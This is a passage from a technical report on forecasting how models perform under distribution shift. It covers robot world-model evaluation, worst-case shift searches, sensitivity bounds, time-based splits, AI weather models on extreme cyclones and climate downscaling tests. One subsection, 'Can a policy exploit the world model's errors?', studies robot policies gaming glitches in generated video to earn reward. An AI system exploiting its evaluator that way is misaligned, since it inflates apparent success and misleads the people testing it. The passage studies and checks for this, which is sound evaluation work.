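The forecasts were too low for the original policy and far too high for the noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the world model preserves rankings. That holds across the four groups of tasks and across the three noise levels, but not when the original policy is compared with the noisy ones. Averaged over the four groups, the original policy succeeds 66% of the time, but the world model predicted 42%. The policy with the least noise succeeds 9% of the time, but the world model predicted 50%. The MMRV for the original and the three noisy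 versions is therefore about 0.29. The 50% forecast has a standard error of 15 points, so another run might have ranked the two policies correctly, but a tester who relied on this run would have chosen the policy that succeeds only 9% of the time.

One likely cause is that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so world models have few examples of what follows a bad movement. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found that existing world models reproduced failed runs less accurately than successful ones. The paper's system, HF-WM, is trained on altered commands, such as opening the gripper too early. No real video of the result exists, so the training uses two automatic scores, which measure whether the generated movement matches the command and whether the scene obeys basic physics. In video generated before this training, a cup stayed in mid-air after the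 gripper released it, but afterwards it fell. The error in following commands dropped from 0.376 to 0.336 on failed runs, close to the 0.328 on successful ones.

### Higher correlations in 2026

Several papers from 2026 report correlations close to 1 between forecast and reference results. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared its forecasts with RoboArena, a public leaderboard of real robot trials, and HF-WM used trials from the same source. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, 2026) compared its forecasts with results from a conventional simulator.

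| Study | What it compared | Closed loop? | Truth | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | 1 policy under 4 changes | Yes | Real robot | 0.86 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 policies | Yes | Real robot | 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies | No | Real robot | 0.983 |
| *Pelican-Sim 1.0* | 5 stages of one policy's training | No | Simulator | 0.994 |

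The correlations that Ma and colleagues report for measures of video quality compare world models, not policies, so they don't belong in this table.

HF-WM and Pelican-Sim both predicted success rates to within about 2.4 points on average, but neither test was closed-loop. The world model received a complete sequence of movements and generated the video that should result. In HF-WM's test, those movements were recorded in the same real trials whose success rates were being predicted. Recorded movements can reveal how a trial went, because a robot that has grasped a cup carries it to the shelf, while one that has missed may try again. A tester forecasting success in a new kitchen would not have these recordings.

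Jeon and colleagues started from the first images of RoboArena trials and generated 4,186 videos of 30 seconds each, which took 100 hours of computing on one type of high-end chip. A vision-language model scored each video from 0 to 5, with partial credit if the robot was making progress when the video broke down. The scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard, about what one swap between neighbouring policies would give. When videos were scored only as success or failure, the correlation was 0.922. In a check of some 100 videos, the model's scores were about one point too high on average, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed. The method can therefore rank policies well, but it doesn't give a reliable success rate.

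They also edited the first images to show eight extreme settings, including a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an operating room. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. This is weak evidence that the scores predict performance in a spacecraft, because nobody tested the robots in one. If the real ranking in a spacecraft differed from the leaderboard, such a high correlation would count against the forecast.

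### Does the agreement depend on the chosen policies?

A high correlation is easier to achieve when the policies' real success rates differ widely. Suppose a world model's forecasts have a typical random error of 5 percentage points. The correlation would be about 0.97 if the real success rates were spread evenly from 10% to 80%, but about 0.50 if they were spread evenly from 60% to 70%. Stammel and colleagues' pneumonia detectors posed a similar problem because they fell into two clusters.

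*Pelican-Sim 1.0* is particularly open to this objection because its five policies are stages of a single training run, selected to vary in success. Its results also show that a high correlation can occur alongside ranking errors. Before the world model was trained on any runs from the test tasks, the correlation was 0.902, but the MMRV was 0.162 and Kendall's tau was 0.6. These figures imply that two pairs of neighbouring policies were in the wrong order and that the real gap within a pair averaged about 20 points. After 200 practice runs in the target simulator, the order was perfect, and after 1,000 the average error had fallen from 8.6 to 2.4 points. The practice runs came equally from the five policies under test, and a tester would first have to collect such runs in any new condition.

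RoboWorld's result is harder to dismiss because its eight policies were all the publicly available ones on the leaderboard. But with only eight, a few very good or very bad policies could account for much of the correlation.

A more demanding test is to choose between several attempts by the same policy. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* had a policy propose ten sequences of movements for each starting position, generated a video of each, and carried out the one that a judge rated highest. Success in the simulator rose from 43.2% with a single proposal to 63.8%. A perfect choice among the ten would have given 68.1%. When the judge saw only the first image and the planned movements, success was 48.7%, so most of the gain came from the generated videos. This is good evidence that the world model can capture much finer differences than those between early and late stages of training, at least after 500 practice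 runs on the tasks.

The gain was much smaller in a similar test of HF-WM. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports that choosing among four proposals at each step raised the success rate on 90 simulated tasks from 27.8% to 30.0%.

### Can a policy exploit the world model's errors?

If objects sometimes jump into the gripper in generated videos, a policy could score well by triggering this glitch. A policy trained only on real demonstrations would trigger it by accident. The risk is greater when developers train a policy inside the world model, because the training rewards anything that looks like success. WorldGym predicted a 50% success rate for a policy that succeeded 9% of the time, which shows how large such an error can be.

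*Pelican-Sim 1.0* tested whether a policy trained on generated videos had mainly learned to exploit their glitches by measuring its success in a conventional simulator. Average success there rose from 62.7% to 75.4%, with gains on all five tasks, whereas a policy that mainly exploited glitches should not have improved. The training method gave less reward for videos that looked physically wrong and discarded the worst ones. Training directly in the simulator achieved 83.8%, so the generated videos were a useful but imperfect substitute.

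This experiment shows that training improved the policy's real performance, but not that the world model could still predict that performance accurately afterwards. A policy's real success could rise by 13 points while its predicted success rises by 30. To check for this, a tester would have to compare predicted and real success again after the training, using policies that the world model had helped to produce.

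## Which plausible change would harm the model most?

A shifted test usually describes one target that the tester picked beforehand, such as a town where half the patients are over 65. A model can pass several such tests and still fail after a change that nobody tried. The tester can instead describe a whole set 𝒫 of plausible targets and search it for the one where the model does worst:

max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

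The result depends heavily on which changes the tester allows. If only the share of patients over 65 can vary, and only between 10% and 50%, the clinic model's worst accuracy is 80%. If that share can take any value, the worst accuracy is 70%, in a town with no younger patients. If the diagnoses can also change without limit, the worst accuracy is zero for any model. A useful set of changes must exclude impossible ones but include those that might happen.

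### Changing how doctors order tests

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, build the set from causal mechanisms, the processes that determine each variable from its causes. In their example, a model predicts a disease Y from a laboratory test. Half the patients are sick. Doctors order the test (O = 1) for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones, and the result L tends to be higher in the sick. The distribution is a product of three mechanisms:

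p(y, o, l) = p(y) · p(o | y) · p(l | o, y).

Another hospital may have the same patients and the same laboratory but order tests more or less often. Only the middle factor then changes.

A doctor's decision to order the test is itself a sign of disease, and the model uses it. It predicts that every untested patient is healthy. The example's settings imply these accuracies:

| | Healthy patients | Sick patients |
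|---|---|---|
| Tested | 31% | 93% |
| Not tested | 100% | 0% |

With the original testing rates, overall accuracy is 75%.

To change the rates, the tester adds a number δ to the log-odds of testing:

logit p_δ(O = 1 | y) = logit p_s(O = 1 | y) + δ.

With δ = −1.05, the odds of a test fall to about a third of what they were. Doctors now test 11% of healthy patients and 49% of sick ones. The other two factors cancel in the importance weight, which leaves

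w_δ(o, y) = p_δ(o | y) / p_s(o | y).

An untested sick patient gets a weight of 0.51/0.27 = 1.9, and a tested healthy patient gets 0.11/0.27 = 0.4. The weighted accuracy is 69%. The tester can calculate this without records from the other hospital, but needs to know which mechanism might change.

This change alters both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y), so it is neither covariate shift nor label shift. The share of untested patients who are sick rises from 27% to 37%, which changes P(Y|X). P(X|Y) changes because testing is one of the model's inputs.

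The tester can use one δ for sick patients and another for healthy patients, or change several mechanisms at once. For a yes-or-no variable, the original probabilities can have any form. Continuous variables need a distribution from a standard family. For example, age could follow a bell curve whose mean the tester can move.

### Searching with an approximation

With dozens of parameters, nobody can try every combination. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near the source distribution by a quadratic function:

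E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E_s[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here δ is the list of all the parameters, g is the slope of the loss and H its curvature. If a single δ applies to all patients, both are averages of covariances in the source data:

g = E_s[cov(ℓ, O | Y)] and H = E_s[cov(ℓ, (O − E_s[O|Y])² | Y)].

The slope compares the losses of tested and untested patients with the same disease status. If tested patients have higher losses, more testing raises the average loss. The curvature compares patients whose testing status is unusual for their disease status with the rest. In the example, the unusual patients are healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not, and the model does badly on both groups.

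With a loss of 1 for each error, the slope is −0.024 and the curvature is 0.074, so a small increase in testing would help the model slightly, while a large change in either direction would hurt it. For δ = −1.05, the approximation gives an accuracy of 68.2%, and the true accuracy is 68.8%. The approximation is less accurate for larger shifts. For δ = −4, it gives 6%, but the true accuracy is 52%.

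The tester then limits the total size of the change, √(Σδᵢ²) ≤ λ, and looks for the highest loss within that limit. A quadratic function can have several peaks in such a region, but fast algorithms can find the highest one.

### Why a search can exploit noise

A tester could skip the approximation and search directly for the shift with the worst reweighted accuracy. This tends to exaggerate the danger, because every reweighted estimate contains random error and the search picks the lowest one. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 shifts, the model's true accuracy is 85% under all of them, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 3 points. The lowest estimate will be about 75%, purely because of random error. In practice, the error is largest for shifts that put large weights on a few cases, so the search tends to select shifts where those few cases are misclassified.

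Thams and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier that predicts gender from pictures of faces. They made the pictures with a generator, trained on photographs of celebrities, that can draw a face with given attributes, such as baldness, glasses or lipstick. The search could make eight attributes more or less common, by amounts that depended on other attributes such as age and gender, which gave 31 parameters. They set λ to 2 and repeated the search on 100 validation sets of 1,000 images each.

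The classifier's accuracy was 91.2% on the original distribution and 87.4% under the shifts found with the approximation. One typical shift made baldness more common among older women (from 5% to 11%) and lipstick less common among young women (from 92% to 87%). This shift did more harm than any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

The direct search with weights found milder shifts, with a true accuracy of 88.9%, but predicted 82.1%. Its predictions were off by 0.069 on average, compared with 0.015 for the approximation. The gap grew when the researchers allowed larger shifts. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

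| Limit λ | Approximation's shift: true | Approximation's prediction | Prediction from weights | Direct search's shift: true | Direct search's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 88.9 | 82.1 |
| 6 | 73.6 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 74.6 | 46.3 |
| 10 | 64.8 | 46.6 | 62.5 | 59.6 | 13.0 |

The most reliable procedure was to find the shift with the approximation and then estimate its effect with weights. For the largest shifts, the direct search found a more harmful change, but its prediction of 13% was 47 points too low. Estimating the effect on labelled cases not used in the search should remove most of this exaggeration.

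The "true" accuracies come from new pictures that the same generator produced with the shifted attributes. Pictures of people with the same attributes, such as bald older women, therefore looked alike before and after the shift, as the method assumes. The experiment shows that the calculation works, but not that it would predict accuracy on photographs from another country. Thams and colleagues also note that the method can't represent a change in the images when the recorded attributes stay the same.

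### The worst fifth of the patients

Another way to define the set of plausible changes is to specify only a minimum subpopulation size. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) considers every subpopulation that makes up at least a share s of the source and differs from it only in the mix of some chosen attributes Z. Let μ(z) be the model's average loss on people with attributes z. The worst-case loss is the average of μ over the share s of people in the source for whom μ is highest.

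For the clinic, let Z be age group and s be 20%. The worst fifth then contains all 100 older patients and 100 of the younger ones, and the model is 80% accurate on them. Half of this group is over 65, as in the town.

Averaging within each age group matters. If a tester instead selected patients by their individual results, the worst 12% of the clinic's patients would be the 120 the model got wrong, and its accuracy on them would be zero.

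When Z contains many attributes or continuous ones, the tester has to estimate μ with another model. Li and colleagues correct for that model's errors much as a doubly robust estimator does.

They suggest choosing s by looking at a real group of concern. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the least represented racial group aged 50 or over makes up 5% of patients, so a tester who wants to protect groups of that size would set s to 5%. The tester can also report the smallest subpopulation size for which the worst case is still acceptable, which is 20% if the clinic requires 80% accuracy.

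Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, generalise this reversed question by looking for the smallest change that pushes the loss past a threshold, where a change can reweight the cases, alter their inputs or do both. On census income data, a model trained on deliberately altered inputs withstood larger input alterations than the alternatives, while a model trained with extra emphasis on high-loss cases withstood more reweighting. Which of the two is more robust therefore depends on how the tester weighs input alterations against reweighting.

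Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness to Dataset Shift*, apply the idea to a single mechanism. They divide the variables into those whose distribution stays fixed (Z), those that may shift given Z (W) and the rest (V):

p(v, w, z) = p(v | w, z) · p(w | z) · p(z).

The tester then takes the worst share s within every group that has the same Z. To study test ordering, Z would include age and disease status, and W would be the decision to order a test. The patients stay the same and only the doctors' decisions change. (Li and colleagues dispute the proof behind this paper's estimator, but not the definition of the worst case.)

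### A hospital that tests only healthy patients

Thams and colleagues object that even a modest-looking size can describe an impossible situation. In their example, the model does worst on the 27% of healthy patients who are tested and the 27% of sick patients who are not. The worst 20% of healthy patients are therefore all tested and the worst 20% of sick patients are all untested, which describes a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. The model's accuracy there is 16%. The same happens for any size below 27%.

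Subbaswamy and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem by translating subpopulation size into a quantity that doctors can judge. They studied a sepsis model at a hospital where 11% of emergency patients received a certain test. For each subpopulation size, they calculated the largest share of its patients who could have been tested. Domain experts considered 50% the highest plausible rate, which corresponds to a worst-case subpopulation of 21% of patients. Within that limit, an ordinary model could become less accurate than a rule that never predicts sepsis, while a model trained to withstand changes in testing remained more accurate than that rule.

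This only partly answers the objection, because the limit restricts how many patients are tested but not which ones. For example, if 40% of septic patients went untested at the original hospital, the worst 21% of them could all be untested.

The alternative that Thams and colleagues propose is to show the worst shift to experts, exclude it if it is unrealistic, and search again. They illustrate this in three rounds:

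| Allowed change in testing | Worst case found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | All healthy patients tested, no sick ones | 16% |
| δ may differ by up to 1 between sick and healthy patients | Nobody tested | 50% |
| Same δ for everyone, and overall testing falls by at most 20 points | 11% of healthy and 49% of sick patients tested | 69% |

The final figure is close to the original 75%, but most of the improvement came from experts' judgements. A tester who keeps excluding shifts until the accuracy looks acceptable can make almost any model pass. Experts would have less opportunity to do this if they saw the proposed shifts without the accuracies.

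Considering too broad a set of changes can also lead to the wrong choice of model. In a related simulation, Thams and colleagues compared the full model with one that used only the patient's age, which no change in testing can affect. The age-only model looks safer if any change is possible, but the full model had the lower worst-case loss when the odds of a test could rise or fall by a factor of up to 4.5.

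Subbaswamy and colleagues found a similar reversal with their sepsis models. When they let age, disease and testing shift together, both models fell below the threshold after small shifts and had nearly identical worst-case accuracies. This is probably because sepsis could then become more common, which lowers the accuracy of any model that misses many cases.

They also checked one prediction against a real second hospital, where 23% of patients received the test. The ordinary model's accuracy there nearly matched the worst case predicted for that testing rate. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and real accuracy can be higher than the worst case. Sepsis was also more common at the second hospital (2.8% against 2.1%). That difference alone would lower the accuracy of a rule that never predicts sepsis by 0.7 points, so the testing rate may not explain the model's whole drop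 in accuracy.

### When the diagnoses themselves may differ

The changes in test ordering altered P(Y|X) through a mechanism the tester had named. Often the cause is unknown, as with the unrecorded smokers in the town. Concept shift is common in tabular data, so it is risky to assume there is none. In a sensitivity analysis, the tester instead assumes a limit on the size of the shift and calculates every result possible within that limit.

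Suppose the odds that the model is right at the clinic can change by a factor of up to 1.5 in each age group. Among older patients, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. They could fall to 1.56 (61% accuracy) or rise to 3.5 (78% accuracy).

| | At the clinic | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 90% | 86% | 93% |
| Over 65 | 70% | 61% | 78% |
| Town, half of each | 80% | 73% | 85% |

Accuracy in the town would therefore be between about 73% and 85%. This range reflects only the possible concept shift. Adding the sampling error from the clinic's 1,000 patients widens it to roughly 68% to 89%.

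The odds that a model is right are hard to judge in advance. Steingrimsson and colleagues instead multiply everyone's odds of the outcome by the same factor, and they choose the range of factors from outcome rates that seem plausible in the target population. Their example is a model that predicts death within ten years of heart surgery. Among the source patients, who had declined to join a clinical trial, 18.6% died. The researchers assumed that the rate among the trial's surgery patients was between half and twice that. The estimated Brier score then ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Giving every patient a 50% risk would score 0.25, so the model could be anywhere from fairly good to worse than this uninformative prediction.

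*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) develops a similar analysis for the effects of medical treatments. It limits how much more or less likely each outcome can become in the target. According to the paper, limiting only the change in the average outcome can leave the bounds too wide to be informative. This problem doesn't arise for accuracy, because the average of a variable that is either 0 or 1 determines its whole distribution.

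### Comparing two models on the same unknown outcomes

The ranges can be too wide to show which of two models is better. Model B, the clinic's alternative, is right on 86% of younger patients and 82% of older ones. With the same factor of 1.5, its accuracy in the town would be between 78% and 89%, which overlaps model A's range of 73% to 85%. Comparing the extremes of the two ranges, B could be anywhere from 8 points worse than A to 15 points better.

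Those extremes can't occur together, because both models face the same patients. When the models make the same prediction, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose that at the clinic they disagree on 10% of younger patients, with B right in 30% of those cases, and on 20% of older patients, with B right in 80%. These figures are consistent with the two models' accuracies there. The town's records show how often the models disagree in the town. Suppose those rates are the same as at the clinic. If the odds that B is right in a disagreement can change by a factor of up to 1.5, then B is between 1.8 and 6.1 points more accurate than A in the town.

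Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences*, derive bounds of this kind for models that predict a patient's chance of survival. Let q_A and q_B be the two predictions for a patient, and let m be the unknown survival rate among target patients with that pair of predictions. The difference between the two Brier scores, B minus A, is

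E_t[q_B² − q_A² − 2(q_B − q_A) · m].

The unknown rate m is multiplied by the gap between the models' predictions, so it has little effect where the models nearly agree. The log-odds of m may differ from their value in the source by up to γ in either direction, and the difference may vary between pairs of predictions. The tester finds the limits by setting m to its highest or lowest allowed value for each pair.

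They tested the method on three real transfers: from Dutch to German breast cancer patients, from earlier to later patients at the Dutch hospital, and between two successive trials for a childhood kidney cancer. For each, they compared an existing model with a new one and set the target outcomes aside until after the analysis. Bounding the two models separately gave ranges 1.8 to 16 times as wide as bounding the difference between them directly.

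The narrower ranges settled more comparisons, though still a minority. The researchers split each dataset in 100 ways and allowed the odds of survival to change by a factor of up to about 1.2 (γ = 0.2). After allowing for sampling error, the direct method favoured the new model in 30, 11 and 8 of the splits, compared with 1, 0 and 0 for separate bounds. All other results were inconclusive.

None of these verdicts contradicted the estimates from the later outcomes. This is limited evidence, because every later estimate favoured the new model, so the data contained no case in which such a verdict could have been wrong. In simulations where the existing model was better, the direct method wrongly favoured the new one at most once in 1,000 runs. But its confidence intervals were too narrow when many source patients had dropped out before their outcome was known. With the heaviest dropout, its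 95% intervals contained the true value only 81 to 86% of the time.

### How large a change should the tester allow?

The factor of 1.5 for the clinic was arbitrary, and the town's unlabelled records can't show whether it is large enough. In one of the twelve main comparisons by Choi and colleagues, the estimate from the later outcomes lay outside the calculated range, even though that range allowed the odds to change by a factor of 1.65. The shift may have been larger, but sampling error or a badly fitted model could also explain the mismatch.

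*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper about using language models in place of consumer panels, suggests setting the limit from the visible change in the inputs, as Jin and colleagues did. For the original town, their rule allowed an error of 43 points in either direction, a range too wide to be useful.

Past transfers can give a rough sense of scale. The accuracy of Cai and colleagues' employment model, for example, fell from 70% to 61%, which cut its odds of being right by a factor of 1.5. Part of that drop came from a change in the inputs, so concept shift alone probably reduced the odds by less. Other transfers caused much larger drops.

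A wider limit covers more possible changes but gives a vaguer answer, and it doesn't help if the tester has misjudged what kind of change to expect. *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (2026) notes that when prediction intervals assume label shift, allowing more varied changes in the outcome frequencies can't correct for a change in P(X|Y).

A tester who can't justify any single limit on the size of a change can report how large a change would overturn each conclusion. If the town needs an accuracy of at least 75%, model A could fall below that level if concept shift cut its odds of being right by a factor of 1.36 in both age groups. Model B's lead over A is less fragile, because it could disappear only if the odds that B is right when the two models disagree fell by a factor of about 2.

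## How can a test stand for a future that has produced no data yet?

The town already exists, so the clinic could get its records or even have a few of its patients diagnosed, but neither is possible for the clinic's own patients in 2040. Without any target cases, a tester can't compute weights from records, check overlap or measure how far the inputs have moved.

Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to have a stroke within a year, and 60 of them would have one if nobody intervened. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the strokes. Only 30 patients then have a stroke, so the share of correct warnings falls from 60% to 30% because the model was useful. The town, by contrast, had the same patients and diagnoses whichever model it chose. Here the distribution of future cases depends on the model f, and the loss to forecast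 is

R(f) = E_{P_f}[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where P_f is the distribution that arises when people use f. Records from before the model's introduction can't show this effect.

Testers use several substitutes for the missing data, each with its own assumption:

| Substitute | Procedure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Later data | Train on earlier records, test on later ones | The next change will resemble past ones |
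| Withheld extremes | Remove the strongest cases from training, test on them | Going beyond the record is like going from moderate cases to the strongest recorded ones |
| Projected trend | Reweight today's cases to match a forecast, such as an older population | The forecast is right and nothing else changes |
| Simulated future | Train on a simulator's past, test on its future | The real relation between inputs and outcomes will change as it does in the simulator |

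### An ageing clinic

Suppose the share of the clinic's patients over 65 is expected to rise from 10% to 20% and then 30%. If the model stays right on 90% of younger patients and 70% of older ones, its accuracy at a share s is

A(s) = (1 − s) × 90% + s × 70%,

which gives 88%, 86% and 84%. On a graph, the three forecasts lie on a perfectly straight line. That is not a finding about ageing. The line is straight because the tester held both accuracies fixed, and any other pair of fixed accuracies would also have produced one. The data determine only the slope, and not very precisely. The 20-point gap between the age groups has a standard error of 4.7 points, so each ten-point rise in the share of older patients costs between about 1 and 3 points of accuracy.

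The same population forecast is compatible with quite different results if accuracy among the over-65s changes too:

| Share over 65 | Accuracy for over-65s stays at 70% | Falls 5 points per step | Rises 5 points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 20% | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| 30% | 84% | 81% | 87% |

The scenario in the third column could occur if people live longer and more of the over-65s are over 85. The scenario in the last column could occur if future pensioners have fewer of the unrecorded illnesses that make the model's predictions wrong. Finer age groups would help with the first scenario but not the second.

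The population forecast is probably a smaller source of error than the estimate of the model's accuracy on older patients. Everyone who will be over 65 in 2040 is already over 50, so demographers can count them. If older patients make up 30% of the total, an error of 3 points in that share changes the predicted overall accuracy by 0.6 points, while an error of 5 points in the accuracy for older patients changes it by 1.5.

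A tester could try the method on past data, but the check is weak if the population has changed little. If 6% of the clinic's patients were over 65 ten years ago, the formula implies that accuracy has since fallen from 88.8% to 88%. With 1,000 patients at each date, the difference has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the tester could neither confirm nor refute a fall of 0.8 points.

### Training on earlier data and testing on later data

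A chronological split trains the model on records up to, say, 2023 and tests it on records from 2024, whereas a random split puts patients from the same months into both the training and the test set. The tester can repeat the chronological split with several cut-off dates and use the past drops in performance to forecast the next one.

The method requires dates, which many public datasets lack. *TabReD* (2024), a collection of industrial prediction tasks with time-based splits, examined existing benchmarks for tabular data. It found 53 datasets that might contain changes over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by time. *Wild-Time* (2022) collects seven datasets with natural changes over time, drawn from different fields, and includes a procedure for testing models that keep learning as new data arrive.

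To tell whether time lowered a model's score on later data, the tester also needs its score on unused cases from the training period, and has to allow for random variation between training runs. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that, on one TabReD dataset, the error of one neural network had a standard deviation of 0.071, compared with 0.0004 for XGBoost. On the same dataset, the average errors of XGBoost and a simple linear model differed by only 0.0085 in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025). A single training run of that neural network could therefore suggest, by chance, that time had a large effect or none.

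Past drops in performance range from moderate, as with the New York insurance model, to very large, as at the hospital that replaced its record system. No split of the data from before the replacement could have predicted the hospital's drop, because the hospital was still using the old codes. The music service's sudden rise in cancellations was similarly hard to foresee.

Testing whether one change predicts the next requires a series of at least three measurements. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published one with four. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report how often successive models produced nine kinds of disallowed content in real use. Four of the nine, in cases per 100,000 answers, were:

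| Content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11 | 38 | 18 | 39 |
| Harassment | 32 | 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35 | 20 | 25 | 16 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31 | 24 | 13 | 11 |

Across all nine, a forecaster who expected each rate to keep moving in the same direction would have been right in 7 of 18 cases. Among the eight cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they would have been right once. These figures describe a series of new models, not one model growing out of date. The rates also tended to move together, so the 18 cases amount to far fewer than 18 independent tests. Still, the figures give no support to predicting that the last change will continue.

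Good average performance on later data can also hide poor performance on rare cases. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested the AI weather model Pangu-Weather on cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted their paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse than those models for the few cyclones that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

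### Removing the strongest storms

A chronological test can't show how a model would handle a storm stronger than any on record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) instead made recorded storms unfamiliar to the model. They used FourCastNet, which takes 20 atmospheric variables, predicts their values six hours later, and repeats this step to forecast several days ahead. They trained it on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015 and tested it on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 in Category 5, the strongest class.

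Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. For one training set, the researchers removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the data. A control set lost the same amount of data but kept the strong storms. The researchers trained five copies of the model on each of five training sets, and each copy took about a week on four high-end chips.

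Hurricane Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa in 2023. Nearly all forecasts from the models trained on the full data or the control set also reached that level. Every forecast from the models trained without strong tropical storms stayed above 980 hPa and showed Lee weakening at first. Over all 20 storms, these models' forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken towards the range it was trained on. The control set rules out the smaller amount of training data as the cause.

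The models trained with and without strong storms did about equally well on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms, so the usual scores didn't reveal the failure. Checking the physics wouldn't have revealed it either, because neither group reproduced the proper balance between wind and pressure near a storm's centre.

Removing strong storms from only one ocean hurt the forecasts less. Without strong storms from the western Pacific, the model still forecast 3 of the 13 test storms there about as well as the model trained on everything, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other oceans. Every training set also included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help, probably because different physical processes drive them. So overlap between the training and test storms in a single variable, such as pressure,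 was not enough for the model to forecast the test storms well.

The experiment is strong evidence that a model trained this way doesn't extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones. Applying this result to a record-breaking storm means assuming that the step from Category 2 to Category 5 is like the step from Category 5 to something stronger. Sun and colleagues tested only one AI weather model, but they expect others to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way.

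*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 storms. The two in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based forecasting system, and their relative advantage was larger near cyclones than across the globe. The models were trained on records that include strong cyclones, so the result doesn't show whether they can forecast unprecedented ones.

Testers can also create a storm that never happened. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to its starting conditions that would turn it west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. In the resulting forecast, the storm's pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They found similar solutions for four other hurricanes. These storms are useful for emergency planning, but as test cases they lack an observed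 outcome, because a weather model predicts what happens after the altered start.

### A simulator's future as the truth

Global climate models typically divide the world into cells 100 to 200 km wide, which are too coarse for planning in a single town. Statistical downscaling uses past data to estimate how local temperatures relate to a model's coarse values, then applies that relation to the model's projections. It assumes the relation will still hold decades later.

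Climate scientists test this by treating a detailed simulation as if it were the real world. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls this a pseudo-reality or perfect-model experiment. Lanzante, Dixon and colleagues (2018), in *Some Pitfalls in Statistical Downscaling of Future Climate*, carried one out in four steps:

1. Take a simulation with 25 km cells and treat its temperatures as observations.
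2. Average them over 200 km to get coarse inputs.
3. Fit the downscaling method to the simulated years 1979–2008.
4. Apply it to the simulated years 2086–2095 and compare the results with the detailed simulation.

They compared two versions of a common method that corrects each coarse temperature according to its rank among past temperatures. One version works with the temperatures themselves. The other first subtracts the seasonal average and adds it back afterwards. The table gives their skill, a score based on the size of the errors, where higher is better:

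| Place and period | Temperatures as they are | Average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| South Florida in July, past | 42.8 | 39.9 |
| South Florida in July, future | 5.1 | 42.1 |
| Colorado mountains in May, past | 29.0 | 21.8 |
| Colorado mountains in May, future | 71.2 | 24.7 |

In Florida, the version that scored slightly better on past data failed almost completely on future data. The coarse cell there covers both land and sea, so it is cooler than the land alone. By the 2090s, most of the cell's July temperatures are above the highest in the training data. The method corrects them all by the amount that suited the old maximum, which makes them much too hot. Subtracting the average removes most of this lack of overlap between the training and future temperatures.

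In Colorado, subtracting the average caused the problem. On past May days with snow on the ground, the local temperature was often about 10 °C lower than the coarse value. The simulated future has no snow there in May, but once the average is subtracted, ordinary future days look like the snowy days of the past. Snow is not among the inputs, so the method makes those future days too cold.

Lanzante and colleagues picked these places to explain the worst failures. Both versions still made the coarse temperatures considerably more accurate when averaged over the United States. In an earlier experiment they cite, another method cut the error by about 50% in the past and by 30 to 40% in the future.

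Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues (2026), in *CORDEX-ML-Bench*, ran a much larger test of this kind. Thirteen institutions contributed 40 versions of machine-learning downscaling for three regions. The teams received the inputs for the test periods but not the answers. When the models had learned only from the simulated years 1961–1980, nearly all of them underestimated the change between 1981–2000 and 2041–2060:

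| | Warming of the year's hottest day | Increase in rain on the year's wettest day |
|---|---|---|
| Alps, simulated | 2.3 °C | 7.5% |
| Southern Africa, simulated | 2.7 °C | 18.2% |
| New Zealand, simulated | 2.3 °C | 18.5% |
| Most models' forecasts | 1.5–2.0 °C | 2–8% |

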